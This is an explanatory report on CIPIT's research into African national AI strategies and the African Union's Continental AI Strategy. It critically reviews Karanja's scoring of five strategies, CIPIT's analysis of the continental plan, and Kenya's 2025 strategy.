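# CIPIT's research on African national AI strategies and the African Union's Continental AI Strategy

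## What is CIPIT, and which policies does it study?

The Centre for Intellectual Property and Information Technology Law (CIPIT) is a research centre at Strathmore University, a private university in Nairobi, Kenya. Since about 2020, much of its work has concerned artificial intelligence (AI), especially African governments' plans for it. These plans are usually national AI strategies, documents in which a government sets its priorities for AI, assigns them to institutions and lists the actions it intends to take. In July 2024 the African Union (AU), which has 55 member states, endorsed a plan for the continent, the Continental AI Strategy.

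CIPIT's researchers have scored five national AI strategies against their own checklist, analysed the African Union's Continental AI Strategy and commented on Kenya's strategy. They also argue that African countries should base their AI rules on their own conditions instead of copying rules from Europe or North America. They write partly for officials in countries that haven't finished a first strategy. These officials may use the findings as a guide, so it matters how reliable the findings are.

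### History, people and money

Isaac Rutenberg, an intellectual property lawyer with a doctorate in chemistry, founded CIPIT at Strathmore Law School. On its fifth anniversary, CIPIT recalled that it had held its inaugural event in August 2012. Its main projects at the time of the anniversary were still a legal clinic for intellectual property, a course in patent drafting, and databases of trade marks and patents. CIPIT's *Who We Are* gives the study of intellectual property as the centre's original purpose and lists AI, data governance, cyber law and digital identity as the fields it has since taken up.

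Melissa Omino, who now directs the centre, studies how countries of the Global South negotiate intellectual property provisions in trade agreements. According to Creative Commons' short biography, *Melissa Omino*, she approaches her research through "an African lens and a Human Rights lens". Her AI policy team is small. The acknowledgements in CIPIT's continent-wide survey, *The State of AI in Africa Report* (2025), list Omino as principal investigator, one research fellow (Florence Ogonjo), four research assistants and three interns. Seven of these nine people are at the start of their careers. The team's size and limited experience probably help explain why the centre works from documents and seldom from fieldwork.

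The Artificial Intelligence for Development in Africa (AI4D) programme first funded CIPIT's AI work. Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC), a public body that funds research in poorer countries, launched the programme in December 2020 with Sida, the Swedish government's aid agency. IDRC's *Meet the AI4D Africa partners leading policy research* describes a four-year partnership worth 20 million Canadian dollars, with grants of 300,000 to 1.2 million dollars for policy partners chosen through open calls. CIPIT became the programme's policy think tank for Eastern Africa, and Research ICT Africa took the same role in the south. IDRC has since brought in Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office as its partner in a wider group of AI4D funders.

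The grant funded work to influence policy as well as study it. The project's general objective is to "inform and shape policies and strategies on Artificial Intelligence", according to AI4D's project page for the Kenyan centre, *Developing responsible artificial intelligence in Africa*, which lists Rutenberg as principal investigator. CIPIT's other backers include the Hewlett Foundation and the research network Open AIR. Ford Foundation's *Core support to the Centre for Intellectual Property and Information Technology Law* records a $200,000 grant from October 2025 to September 2028.

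Since June 2025, CIPIT has also called itself the East African AI Policy Hub, covering Kenya, Uganda, Rwanda and Tanzania. Under that name, it has trained two groups of policymakers and regulators in AI governance. It is also helping the Kenyan Judiciary write a framework for using AI in the courts. The framework would allow AI in tasks such as transcription and legal research, and limit its use in judicial reasoning.

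### What CIPIT has published

Six publications matter here:

- 2021: Wairegi, Omino and Rutenberg, in *AI in Africa*, a paper with the subtitle *Framing AI through an African Lens*, proposed a framework for working out who has a stake in AI on the continent.
- 2023: CIPIT brought out its first *State of AI in Africa Report*, the baseline for the later edition.
- September 2024: Karanja, in *Informed approach to the design and formulation of Artificial Intelligence National Strategy*, scored the strategies of Egypt, Mauritius, Rwanda, Nigeria and Benin.
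- 2024: CIPIT's *An In-Depth Analysis of the AU-AI Continental Strategy* went through the principles of the African Union's text and criticised parts of it.
- April 2025: CIPIT's *The Kenya National AI Strategy 2025-2030* set Kenya's new strategy beside the continental one.
- 2025: the second edition of the *State of AI in Africa Report*, as CIPIT describes it, updated the survey and added a part on policies, laws and frameworks.

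Nearly all of this is desk research. Karanja, a research assistant at the centre, relied on "existing secondary sources" for a study funded by IDRC, Sida and AI4D. For the 2025 survey, CIPIT combined government publications, academic literature, reports by development organisations and news coverage, and compared the result with its 2023 edition. Wairegi and colleagues also used public material and added primary data where they could. They ranked their sources by reliability, with major outlets such as the *New York Times* and the *Financial Times* at the top, then national media, then web articles and blogs. Ranking these Western newspapers highest is odd because the paper calls for an assessment "not relying on dominant Western voices".

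Reading published documents is a reasonable way to compare what governments have promised, but they contain little about what ministries did afterwards or how drafts changed in private. This approach also leaves out unpublished strategies. Karanja acknowledges this gap and complains that several African plans are not public.

CIPIT helped develop Kenya's national strategy as well as studying it. It claims a "significant role" in the process, and the drafters used the stakeholder framework from the 2021 paper. In its commentary, CIPIT credits its own researchers with the framework but mentions no other involvement, so a reader could mistake the piece for an outsider's view. CIPIT has a weaker tie to the continental work through its funder AI4D, which also paid for an AI policy project at the African Union's development agency, AUDA-NEPAD. The agency's white paper on AI came before the Continental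 AI Strategy. CIPIT still criticised the Union for producing too many overlapping documents, including the white paper, which suggests that sharing a funder did not soften its judgement in this case.

### Strategies, frameworks, laws and treaties

The documents that CIPIT studies differ considerably in legal force. Karanja defines national strategies as "policy documents that coordinate collective action" towards particular policy objectives. In a strategy, the government sets out what it wants from ministries and agencies. The strategy creates no duties for companies and no rights that citizens could enforce in court, and a later government can drop it without parliament's approval.

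A policy framework is usually an earlier, looser text that sets out principles and headings under which officials will later write a full policy or strategy. South Africa published one in 2024. Titles are a poor guide to a document's type. Rwanda calls its 2022 document a national AI policy, but Karanja and most others who count these documents treat it as a strategy.

Unlike a strategy, a law binds people outside government. A firm that mishandles personal data in Uganda, for example, can break the Data Protection and Privacy Act, which parliament passed in 2019. But in 2025 CIPIT found that the country still had no dedicated AI policy.

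A treaty binds only the states that ratify it. The most relevant one here is the African Union Convention on Cyber Security and Personal Data Protection, or Malabo Convention. It obliges its parties to protect the rights of people whose data others collect and to set up a national data protection authority, and it also covers cybercrime and electronic commerce. It has no rules specifically for AI, but many AI systems depend on the personal data it covers. The Union adopted the convention in 2014, but it needed fifteen ratifications to take effect. Mauritania's was the fifteenth, and the convention came into force in June 2023. Karanja reports that South Africa had doubts about whether the convention was compatible with its existing data protection law.

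Fifteen of the African Union's 55 members have ratified the convention, which is enough for it to take effect but far too few to give the continent a common standard. For the other states, it is at most a model. Karanja recommends that more of them ratify it and that they also use the AU Data Policy Framework of 2022, which she classes as soft law, meaning guidance with some political weight but no legal obligation.

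The Continental AI Strategy is the same kind of guidance, and a government that ignores it breaks no legal obligation. The Union's Executive Council, which consists of ministers from the member states, adopted it in Accra on 18 and 19 July 2024 (African Union, *Continental AI Strategy*, 2024). CIPIT calls it a "guiding document" that each country must first domesticate, or turn into its own policies and laws.

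The European Union can pass regulations that apply directly in every member state, such as its AI Act. The African Union (AU) has no legislature with that power, since its Pan-African Parliament only advises. The AU can propose principles, draft model laws, bring officials together and seek funding. To make binding rules, it has to write a treaty and wait for governments to ratify it, as it did with the Malabo Convention. The Bennett School (2025), a public policy school at Cambridge, reviewed 99 AU documents relevant to AI and found that most were broad digital policies or communiqués with non-binding mandates.

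Yilma and Wodajo (2026) observe in *Strategy as governance* that African policymakers have shown their interest in AI mainly by adopting national and continental policy instruments, which put considerable emphasis on the opportunities AI offers. A study of national strategies therefore covers the main thing African governments have so far produced on AI. It covers much less of the rules that companies and officials have to obey, which are in data protection, consumer and other general laws.

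### Which countries have a strategy?

Six countries recur in CIPIT's work:

| Country | First strategy | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Mauritius | 2018 | Update planned for 2026 |
| Egypt | 2021 | Second edition in 2025 |
| Rwanda | 2022 | |
| Benin | 2023 | |
| Nigeria | August 2024 (draft) | Strategy adopted in 2025 |
| Kenya | March 2025 | Runs to 2030 |

Sources can differ even on these dates, because a government may approve a text in one year and publish it in another. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), for instance, dates Egypt's first strategy to 2020.

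Totals for the continent vary more. Karanja's September 2024 study counted seven national strategies, but its list came from a 2022 survey. The list included Sierra Leone, which the OECD leaves out. In April 2025 CIPIT described Kenya as the sixteenth African country with a strategy. Two months later, the figure given at an Internet Governance Forum session in Oslo was nineteen. Digital Watch's *WS #214 AI Readiness in Africa in a Shifting Geopolitical Landscape* (2025) links that number to Smart Africa, an alliance of governments that was comparing the nineteen strategies. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, has more recently used a total of sixteen.

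The best source for a figure in late 2026 is the table in OECD's *AI governance in Africa*, which names the countries and gives the years. It shows the position in April 2026, after a workshop in Nairobi with officials from twelve countries. It lists seventeen different countries as having adopted a strategy: the six above, plus Tunisia, Ghana, Senegal, Zimbabwe, Algeria, Ethiopia, Mauritania, Zambia, Côte d'Ivoire, Lesotho and Libya. But the table lists Zimbabwe twice, under 2023 and 2026, and includes Lesotho both among the adopters and among the countries still working on a strategy.

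Much of the disagreement is probably about what counts as a strategy. By the OECD's dates, no more than twelve countries had adopted one by the end of 2024. For Kenya to be sixteenth in March 2025, either three others adopted strategies in the first weeks of that year or CIPIT counted drafts, such as Nigeria's, and perhaps documents that the OECD would classify differently. About seventeen is a fair estimate, though sixteen and nineteen are both defensible. By any of these counts, roughly two-thirds of the African Union's members still have no national AI strategy. Karanja drew up her checklist for governments in that position.

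## How did CIPIT score five national strategies, and how reliable are the scores?

Karanja wanted to make African AI policymaking less opaque. When governments kept their strategies unpublished, officials elsewhere couldn't learn from them and outsiders couldn't point out their faults. She scored the five strategies she could obtain to show other governments what good practice looked like. Her concern about opacity seems fair, since CIPESA's *2025 State of Internet Freedom In Africa Report Documents the Implications*, which covers fourteen countries, describes AI policymaking in Africa as often opaque and dominated by state bodies.

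### The checklist

Most of the checklist comes from the World Economic Forum's *A Framework for Developing a National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2019). The Forum's researchers studied the strategies of countries such as Canada, India, Germany and Singapore and interviewed officials who had worked on them. They named no African strategy among their models. They concluded that a "minimum viable" strategy must cover data protection and ethics, research, workforce skills, investment in strategic sectors, and international collaboration.

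Karanja kept four of these and replaced research with the multi-stakeholder model, in which companies, researchers, civil society and affected people help to make policy. Her other source was Smart Africa's *"AI For Africa" Blueprint* (2021), a guide for governments with five pillars: human capital, bringing research to market, networking, infrastructure and regulation. Her five indicators are:

- **Data protection and African ethics:** laws on personal data, preferably in line with the Malabo Convention, and ethical guidance that draws on African values.
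- **Multi-stakeholder model:** open and continuing consultation. Karanja lists nine values for it. For example, governments should make it affordable to take part, and should explain why they accepted or rejected a contribution.
- **Human capital:** education and retraining that suit the country's labour market and its level of digital literacy.
- **Investment in core sectors:** concentrating money on a few important industries, because small sums spread across all of them bring little return.
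- **Regional and international collaboration:** work with other African states on common rules, and a part in global discussions.

Karanja also looked for a SWOT analysis, in which a government lists its strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats before it sets objectives. The Forum recommends this as an early step and cites Finland's strategy as an example. In her rubric, a strategy needs strong evidence of such an analysis to reach the top band.

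The checklist has no separate indicator for infrastructure, although Smart Africa made it a pillar. Karanja mentions electricity and equipment only when she discusses human capital. The omission is serious because the OECD lists computing power and connectivity among the most consistently cited constraints on AI in Africa. Karanja also never scores implementation separately, although she comments on it in all five countries. The World Economic Forum tells governments to write an implementation plan with timelines, a budget and named responsibilities, and warns that a strategy without one will be ineffective.

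### The scores

Karanja gave each of the five indicators a percentage, explained it in a few sentences and averaged the percentages. She rated averages of 70 or more "very good" and those from 50 to 69 "good".

| Country | Data protection and African ethics | Multi-stakeholder model | Human capital | Core sectors | Regional and international collaboration | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
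| Egypt | 80 | 68 | 85 | 68 | 75 | 75 |
| Rwanda | 68 | 72 | 80 | 80 | 70 | 74 |
| Nigeria | 55 | 65 | 70 | 65 | 58 | 63 |
| Benin | 55 | 60 | 65 | 70 | 58 | 62 |
| Mauritius | 51 | 40 | 70 | 87 | 40 | 56 |

Egypt did best on human capital. Under its first strategy, all pupils would learn the basics of AI in preparatory school and could take it as an option at secondary level. Universities and vocational colleges would add AI to their courses, and two ministries had partnered to set up a technical university with AI degrees. Egypt got its lowest score, 68, in two areas. On consultation, Karanja wanted to know how the government would choose the people it consulted, and whether it would keep consulting them once the strategy was under way. On core sectors, she found plenty about the strengths and opportunities of AI in fields such as farming, water and banking, but too little about weaknesses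 and threats.

Rwanda got 80 for both human capital and core sectors. Its government planned a national skills programme, apprenticeships and a corps of teachers for AI and data subjects. It also planned to commission a market study to forecast AI's economic effect in each target industry, then use the findings to design national projects. Rwanda's lowest score was 68, for data protection and ethics. Karanja liked the plan to keep revising the ethical guidelines after consultation, but found little on what privacy law should contain or how it would apply to AI.

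Karanja scored the August 2024 draft of Nigeria's strategy. Its highest score was 70, for human capital. The government proposed a national AI research scheme, coding lessons for children and curriculum changes, but Karanja found that the draft lacked detailed timelines and measures of success. She gave data protection and ethics 55 because the draft had principles such as privacy and fairness but no specific rules, and did not directly name any existing law.

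Benin also scored 55 there, for much the same reason. Its digital code could serve as a legal basis, but its strategy contains few guidelines on data protection. Benin scored 70 on core sectors for four programmes in fields such as farming, health, education and tourism, divided into three phases over five years.

Mauritius has both the highest and the lowest single scores in the study. Most of its 2018 strategy deals with AI in health care, financial technology, farming, the ocean economy and transport, and Karanja gave this coverage 87 because it addresses the difficulties in each sector as well as the benefits. The strategy got 40 on the multi-stakeholder model because it proposed joint projects between companies and universities but said little about how people outside government thought the country should develop and regulate AI. It also got 40 on collaboration because it has no chapter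 on the subject, only foreign experts on its AI council and a brief mention of wanting to be a "regional pioneer". Karanja made some allowance for the strategy's age because few people were discussing these matters in 2018.

### What Karanja recommends

Karanja makes seven recommendations to governments:

1. Carry out a full SWOT analysis and keep it up to date.
2. Write implementation plans with timelines, resources and measures of success.
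3. Set clear procedures for communicating with stakeholders, taking decisions and resolving conflicts.
4. Check every year that the strategy still fits national development plans.
5. Manage by results instead of activities.
6. Find money for the work, including from private and development partners.
7. Evaluate performance against clear measures.

This advice is sensible but general enough to suit almost any government programme. None of the seven recommendations is to publish national strategies, which is odd in a study that began with unpublished ones. None covers data protection or African ethics either, even though three of the five countries had their lowest score there.

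### Errors and gaps in the scoring

Some of the mistakes are simple. Mauritius's five scores average 57.6, not 56. The rubric refers to "all four indicators" and then lists five. The title places the study in sub-Saharan Africa, but Egypt is in North Africa. None of this changes the ranking, since Mauritius would still come last with 57.6. An earlier draft by Karanja, which covered only Egypt, Mauritius and Rwanda, already had the wrong average and the miscount. Two peer reviewers, Florence Ogonjo of CIPIT and Irene Mwendwa of Pollicy, missed both errors, so probably nobody checked the numbers closely.

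The scoring bands are a bigger problem. Karanja gives two lists of bands that don't match. In the one attached to her rubric, "average" runs from 40 to 50 and "below average" covers 40 and under, so Mauritius's two scores of 40 fall in both bands. She calls these scores "adequate", which isn't a band in either list. The rubric was also unsuited to scoring single indicators, because each band describes how well a whole strategy covers all the indicators together. A second scorer couldn't use it to decide whether a chapter on skills deserved 65 or 70.

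A five-point gap can still change a country's label. On core sectors, Karanja said both Nigeria and Benin needed more sectoral detail and specific metrics, but she gave Nigeria 65, or "good", and Benin 70, or "very good". Benin's phased programmes may explain the gap, but she doesn't say how much they added to its score. She reports no second scorer, so readers can't tell how much of any small difference comes from the documents and how much from her own judgement.

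She also seems to have worked in two rounds. According to her footnotes, she consulted the Egyptian, Mauritian and Rwandan texts in September 2023 and the other two in August 2024. The first three countries' scores are the same in the draft and the final version. Her standard may have shifted between rounds. The two countries she read later have identical scores on two indicators, which could reflect such a shift or similar weaknesses in their strategies.

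Two of the indicators combine things that need separate scores. A country could have a strong privacy law and no interest in African ethics, or the reverse, and the combined score wouldn't show which. Karanja proposes Ubuntu, a family of African ideas that hold that a person becomes a person through relations with others, as a guide for AI ethics, but she scores no country on it. Egypt earned credit for planning its own charter for responsible AI and Rwanda for its national guidelines, so in practice "African ethics" meant any ethical code that a government had adapted to its own country.

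The multi-stakeholder indicator covers who helped write a strategy and whom the government promises to consult later. Nigeria scored 65, largely for its drafting process. Its *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2024* (Federal Ministry of Communication, Innovation and Digital Economy, 2024) describes a four-day workshop in April 2024 where Nigerian and foreign experts worked on the strategy together. Rwanda scored 72, mainly for promises of future consultation, such as a yearly forum on its ethical guidelines. It isn't obvious that a promise to consult should earn more than a consultation that took place.

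### How much depends on the weights

Karanja states no weights, so a simple average gives all five indicators equal weight. A government that mainly wants AI to raise farm output or improve clinics might reasonably give core sectors twice the weight of any other indicator. Rwanda scored 80 for core sectors and 370 in total, so counting core sectors twice gives 450, which divided by six is 75.0.

| Country | Equal weights | Core sectors counted twice |
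|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 75.2 | 74.0 |
| Rwanda | 74.0 | 75.0 |
| Nigeria | 62.6 | 63.0 |
| Benin | 61.6 | 63.0 |
| Mauritius | 57.6 | 62.5 |

*Author's calculation from Karanja's scores.*

Rwanda now leads Egypt, and the other three have almost the same score. Egypt's one-point lead and Mauritius's last place in the published ranking therefore mean very little.

Some of the ranking depends less on how the indicators are weighted. Rwanda scored higher than Nigeria and Benin on every indicator, so it would rank above both under any weights. Egypt also beat Nigeria on every indicator, and trailed Benin only on core sectors, by two points. If Karanja's individual scores are roughly right, Egypt and Rwanda had fuller strategies than Nigeria and Benin.

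The scores rate strategy documents, not results, so a country with a fuller strategy isn't necessarily doing more with AI. For example, Karanja criticised Nigeria's draft for weak implementation plans, but Shehu and Onunwa (2025), in *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025*, credited the country with strong participation and implementation. They rated twenty countries for Column, a content company, and gave Nigeria 18 points out of 24, according to Tech Economy (2025). They also put Egypt at the top, alongside Ethiopia, and found Mauritius weak on monitoring and on turning policy into law. Egypt's rating mildly supports Karanja's view of the country, but the criteria are different and Column is not a research institute.

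### Plans without timetables

Karanja's most reliable finding is that governments repeatedly announced aims without saying when they would act, how they would measure success, or how people and institutions would work together. For Nigeria and Benin, she asked for more detail of this kind under all five indicators. For Mauritius, she wanted to know how the government would carry out its plans for data governance and skills. This finding is more reliable than the scores because anyone can check a strategy for dates and targets without having to judge whether it deserves 65 or 70.

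The criticism about implementation doesn't apply equally to all five countries. Rwanda gave each activity a period and a lead institution. Egypt had performance indicators and planned to review progress until 2030, though Karanja still wanted an implementation plan for its international work. Nigeria's draft has chapters on implementation and risks, and she credits it with "evidence of implementation plans" on three indicators. Her complaint about Nigeria is therefore that the plans lack detail.

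Other observers have since reached similar conclusions. Tech Labari's *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* reports that Shehu and Onunwa found few African strategies backed by laws, budgets or accountability. *Funding gap threatens Nigeria's AI growth despite strong implementation* (Ozibo, 2025) highlights their finding that Nigeria's strategy has no dedicated funding. The World Economic Forum recommends an implementation plan that includes a budget, so a checklist with an indicator for implementation would probably have covered it.

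### A second review of African strategies

In *African National Artificial Intelligence Strategies* (2025), Wamuyu and Mambo, two computing scholars at United States International University-Africa in Nairobi, reviewed 45 academic articles, selected from 160, for ideas that could help African governments write strategies. Despite the title, they scored no country, and Mauritius's is the only African AI strategy among their references. Their review therefore can't be used to confirm or correct Karanja's scores.

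They agree with her that a government should begin with its own priorities, strengths and weaknesses, involve its citizens, and invest in skills. The agreement on where to begin isn't independent evidence, because they took that point from the same World Economic Forum framework.

Wamuyu and Mambo are much more relaxed about copying than Karanja, who warns against policy transplants, meaning rules or frameworks copied from elsewhere with little adaptation. They recommend "smart imitation", in which a country copies the useful parts of another's approach and invents the rest. They argue that this is cheaper and less risky than starting from nothing, and that China, Japan and South Korea caught up this way. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Karanja adapted her own checklist from a framework with no African models, which is a fair example of smart imitation.

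Wamuyu and Mambo also say that Mauritius's strategy puts little emphasis on the informal sector, which is the largest employer in most developing countries. Karanja's indicators don't cover this, and she gave the strategy 87 for core sectors. Her score measures how thoroughly a strategy treats the industries that a government has chosen, not whether most people work in those industries.

### Which of the scored strategies are still current?

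Egypt's strategy scored highest in the study, but a second edition has since replaced the version that was scored. Nigeria's final strategy came out in September 2025 and runs to 2029, according to the OECD. It probably keeps much of the draft, since the references in NCAIR's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025) still have access dates from June 2024. In March 2026, Tech Economy's *Nigeria AI strategy* (2026) reported that the National Assembly had not yet given final approval.

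Rwanda's and Benin's strategies appear to be current, while Mauritius's is due for an update. An official looking for a model should read Egypt's second edition and Nigeria's final text before relying on Karanja's account of the earlier versions.

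## What does CIPIT make of the Continental AI Strategy, and do national strategies follow it?

Officials drafting a first national AI strategy can borrow from their neighbours' plans, such as the five Karanja scored, or start from the continental one. In its *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), the African Union recommends that every member state write a national strategy in line with the continental one. CIPIT criticised parts of the continental strategy in 2024, then reported a year later that national strategies matched it. Most of the criticisms are sound, but the later finding shows only that the documents are similar, not that governments used the African Union's strategy to write their own.

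### What the African Union plans

The Continental AI Strategy has five focus areas and fifteen action areas.

| Focus area | Action areas |
|---|---|
| Using AI's benefits | AI in public services; AI in priority sectors such as farming, health and education; AI in private companies; support for start-ups |
| Reducing risks | Governance and regulation; ethical principles; technical standards for safety and security |
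| Building capabilities | Data and computing; information integrity and media literacy; skills; research and innovation |
| Cooperation | Regional coordination; a larger African role in global AI governance; partnerships with the rest of the world |
| Investment | Public and private investment in AI |

The drafters didn't keep to this structure throughout, and a later chapter makes governance a sixth focus area.

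Eight principles guide the plan. The first, "local first", says that Africans should use AI above all to tackle African problems, such as food security and health care, with African solutions and local talent. The others concern well-being, human rights, peace, inclusion, ethics, cooperation and education.

The African Union recommends a "multi-tiered" approach to regulation. Governments would first enforce the laws they already have, including those on data protection, consumer protection and competition, and amend them where necessary. They would then look for gaps in areas such as protection for gig workers, standards for public purchases of AI systems, and the approval of AI as a medical device. The African Union also wants governments to assess how AI systems affect people, and to keep public registers of the systems in use, with details of how to complain. Starting from existing law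 makes sense for countries with few specialist regulators, and the OECD gave much the same advice in 2026.

The timetable runs from 2025 to 2030. In the first phase, which ends in December 2026, the African Union and its members are to set up governance frameworks, write national strategies and look for money. A review follows in 2027, and the main projects start in 2028. The plan has no budget. The African Union still had to build most of the monitoring tools, such as an index of each country's readiness for AI, although CIPIT described the system as a "detailed monitoring and evaluation framework".

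### What CIPIT praised

In its 2024 analysis, CIPIT called the strategy a "firm framework" and commended its commitment to transparency and accountability. It saw the local-first principle as a departure from AI governance that mirrors Western perspectives. It also stressed the public registers, because corruption and mismanagement have eroded trust in African governments. CIPIT argued that officials could entrench those problems if they use AI to collect taxes or pay benefits without proper accountability.

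The African Union used CIPIT's data in the Continental AI Strategy to estimate that more than 2,400 organisations in Africa work on AI innovation. CIPIT doesn't mention this in its analysis of the strategy.

CIPIT reads the Strategy too generously in two places. It says the local first principle moves the "locus of control" over the design, development and regulation of AI to Africa, and cites the Strategy for the phrase. The principle doesn't contain those words, and it covers African needs, talent and culture without mentioning regulation. The African Union does want "sovereign AI capabilities", but that aim appears in the chapter on investment. CIPIT also presents predictive policing as a way to promote peace without mentioning unlawful surveillance, which the African Union lists among the risks of AI.

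### Four criticisms, checked against the text

CIPIT's first complaint is that the Strategy overlaps with two earlier documents from the African Union's development agency, a White Paper with broad goals and a Roadmap with specific actions. CIPIT fears that countries will take different approaches or fall back on established foreign models such as the European Union's. The complaint about overlap is fair. The Strategy's survey of earlier African initiatives includes a 2021 report by the same agency but neither the White Paper nor the Roadmap, so readers can't tell whether the Strategy replaces them. CIPIT's prediction is less convincing. It expects fragmentation mainly because each country will concentrate on its own needs, and countries would do that even if the African Union had published only one document.

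CIPIT also argues that the drafters consulted experts from all over the continent but gave too little weight to the most vulnerable users. It cites only the Strategy's acknowledgements, but the drafting process supports its view. The African Union held its consultations online in April 2024, three months before it adopted the Strategy, although by its own figure only about 40% of Africans used the internet in 2023. The acknowledgements name officials of African and United Nations bodies and a few other experts, but no organisation of disabled people or small farmers. The Strategy does cover these groups at length, and proposes AI training for women, migrants, disabled people and people in remote areas, so the weakness is in who helped to write it.

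CIPIT, which itself relies on foreign grants, also warns that foreign partners may end up defining the African agenda. The strategy's fifteenth action area calls for partnerships with the rest of the world to bring in money and technical help. CIPIT leaves out the African Union's statement that AI development "should primarily rely on" investment from African governments and companies. But the risk remains, because the African Union also admits that African private finance is "insignificant" and plans to seek funds abroad.

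Zambia's government drew up its November 2024 strategy with technical assistance from the Tony Blair Institute and contributions from Finland and a USAID programme, according to the Global Center on AI Governance, a research group whose work AI4D has also funded. The group asks whose priorities guide plans made in this way. The help doesn't prove that outsiders controlled the strategy, and Zambia's choice of mining as a priority sector at least reflects its own economy.

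Finally, CIPIT criticises the local first principle as too general for states at very different levels of development, and asks for specific guidelines covering every stage in the life of an AI system. The African Union accepts the general point, and promises "tailored and adapted" support and a five-year implementation plan that allows for differences in electricity, broadband, skills and law. But it doesn't explain how local first would differ in practice between a country with frequent power cuts and one that already has large data centres. CIPIT is right that this guidance is missing, though it doesn't suggest any wording itself.

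CIPIT's request that countries adapt the plan to their circumstances is also hard to reconcile with its worry about fragmentation when they pursue different priorities. It needed to say which differences matter. Kenya can concentrate on health and Zambia on mining without harming anyone else, but incompatible rules on moving data across borders would make it harder for countries to pool the data they need to build AI systems for shared languages.

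### Kenya's strategy

Kenya launched its strategy in March 2025, after a drafting process that began in April 2024 and included workshops, interviews and a public call for comments. CIPIT published a commentary the following month. It describes a plan with three pillars:

- **AI digital infrastructure:** faster networks such as 5G, and local data centres that could run on green energy.
- **Data:** rules for governing and sharing data securely, and good datasets for training AI.
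- **AI research and innovation:** AI models and products developed in Kenya for local needs.

Four "enablers" support the pillars: governance, talent development, investment, and a culture of ethics, equity and inclusion. The priority uses are in health care, education, agriculture and the public sector.

CIPIT highlights Kenya's ambitions both to lead the continent in AI research and become a net exporter of AI technology and services, and to have data sovereignty, meaning national control over its data. It sees Kenya's strategy as a contribution to the wider African AI ecosystem and counts data sovereignty among the similarities between that strategy and the continental one.

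Kenya's data policy fits the continental strategy less closely than CIPIT suggests. The African Union encourages its members to share data across borders and create regional data pools. In its 2025 survey, CIPIT describes Kenya's policy as ensuring that Kenyan data is used and protected for Kenyan citizens. If every member state applied that policy strictly, the regional pools would contain little data. Kenya could still share some kinds of data, such as climate records, while protecting personal information, but CIPIT doesn't discuss how the two aims would work together.

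CIPIT helped develop the strategy, which may explain why the commentary contains almost no criticism. The Global Center on AI Governance gives a more balanced assessment. It credits Kenya with studying its strengths and limitations before setting goals, and with making some time-bound proposals, such as AI hubs in special economic zones. But it doubts that the government can enforce rules in sensitive areas such as health, because it has struggled to enforce the Data Protection Act, and finds it unclear how Kenya will attract the capital it needs.

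Kenya has since added an implementation roadmap. Williams (2026), in *Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda publish national AI plans*, reports a target of more than 100,000 kilometres of optic fibre by 2027. Outsiders can check this target, but it belongs to a national fibre programme that had already finished two phases. Reaching it would therefore be weak evidence that the AI strategy had made a difference.

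### Do national strategies follow the continental one?

In its 2025 *State of AI in Africa Report*, CIPIT extends the comparison to other countries and concludes that their strategies align with the African Union's. These are six of its examples, in order of date:

| Country | Date of strategy | Features that CIPIT picks out |
|---|---|---|
| Mauritius | 2018 | Manufacturing, financial technology, smart ports, health care |
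| Rwanda | 2022 | Ethical oversight committees, risk assessment, data governance |
| Nigeria | August 2024 (draft) | Ethical AI, private sector development, inclusive governance |
| Zambia | November 2024 | Ethical governance, infrastructure, phased use of AI in education and public services |
| Egypt | 2025 (second edition) | Smart cities, industrial research and development |
| Kenya | March 2025 | Priority sectors, ethics, skills, research centres, data sovereignty |

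CIPIT accepts that countries choose different sectors, and uses Mauritius mainly to illustrate this. But it argues that they share a vision of using AI for development, governing it ethically and building African capacity.

The dates make it hard to show that the continental strategy influenced national ones. Mauritius and Rwanda published their strategies before the African Union adopted its own in July 2024. Nigeria's draft came out a month later, but experts had worked on it in April. CIPIT acknowledges that the earlier strategies share the same pillars, and takes this as a hopeful sign for harmonisation. But if a strategy from 2018 already fits the continental plan, a good fit in 2025 doesn't show that a government followed that plan.

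Many of the shared themes are common worldwide. The African Union notes that 67 countries developed AI strategies between 2017 and 2023, mostly focused on private companies, competitiveness, research and skills. A strategy from almost anywhere would therefore have much in common with the continental one. National strategies may also have influenced the continental strategy, since the African Union's annex summarises six earlier ones, including those of Mauritius and Rwanda.

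There is better evidence for Zambia and Kenya. The Global Center on AI Governance reports that Zambia's strategy lists the continental one among the frameworks it commits to, along with UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and the OECD's principles. Kenya's guiding principles include "local-first", a term the African Union also uses. An explicit reference or a distinctive shared term is less likely to be a coincidence than a common interest in farming and health, but neither proves that the continental strategy changed a decision in either country.

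CIPIT could have tested influence more directly by checking national strategies for the African Union's less common proposals. Public registers of AI systems were an obvious choice, since CIPIT had praised them in 2024, but its comparison of national strategies doesn't include them. The sourcing is also careless in places, as when CIPIT cites Kenya's strategy for a claim about Ghana's.

The comparison still suggests that the plans are broadly compatible, so a government that wants to cooperate with its neighbours won't have to start again. To support the stronger claim that governments have domesticated the continental strategy, CIPIT would need to show what they changed because of it.

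### From fragmentation to "significant strides"

In 2024 CIPIT warned of fragmented implementation, but in 2025 it wrote that African countries were making "significant strides" in aligning their strategies. Both statements could be true, because the first is a forecast of what governments will do and the second describes what they have written. In 2025 CIPIT still said that success would depend on implementation, infrastructure and talent, and it listed uneven regulatory capacity among the risks.

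But the 2025 report doesn't return to the problem of overlapping documents, though there were more of them by then. It describes regional statements on AI from Windhoek in 2022 and Nairobi in 2024, followed by the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, which 54 signatories endorsed in Kigali in April 2025. The signatories committed to an Africa AI Council and a scientific panel. The African Union had already proposed an advisory board, an ethics board and an expert group on peace and security. CIPIT treats the commitments as a shared foundation for regulation and doesn't ask how these bodies would divide the work.

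### Coordination and implementation since 2024

*Strategic paradox* (Turobov, 2025), a Bennett School study of African Union documents, supports CIPIT's earlier worry. It found overlapping drafts and fragmented coordination on AI within the Union. Turobov argues that the Union uses ambitious plans to raise money and build institutions that it doesn't yet have. That can work, but he warns that the plans may no longer match what institutions can deliver. The documents date from 2017 to 2024, so they can't show whether coordination improved once the Continental AI Strategy took effect.

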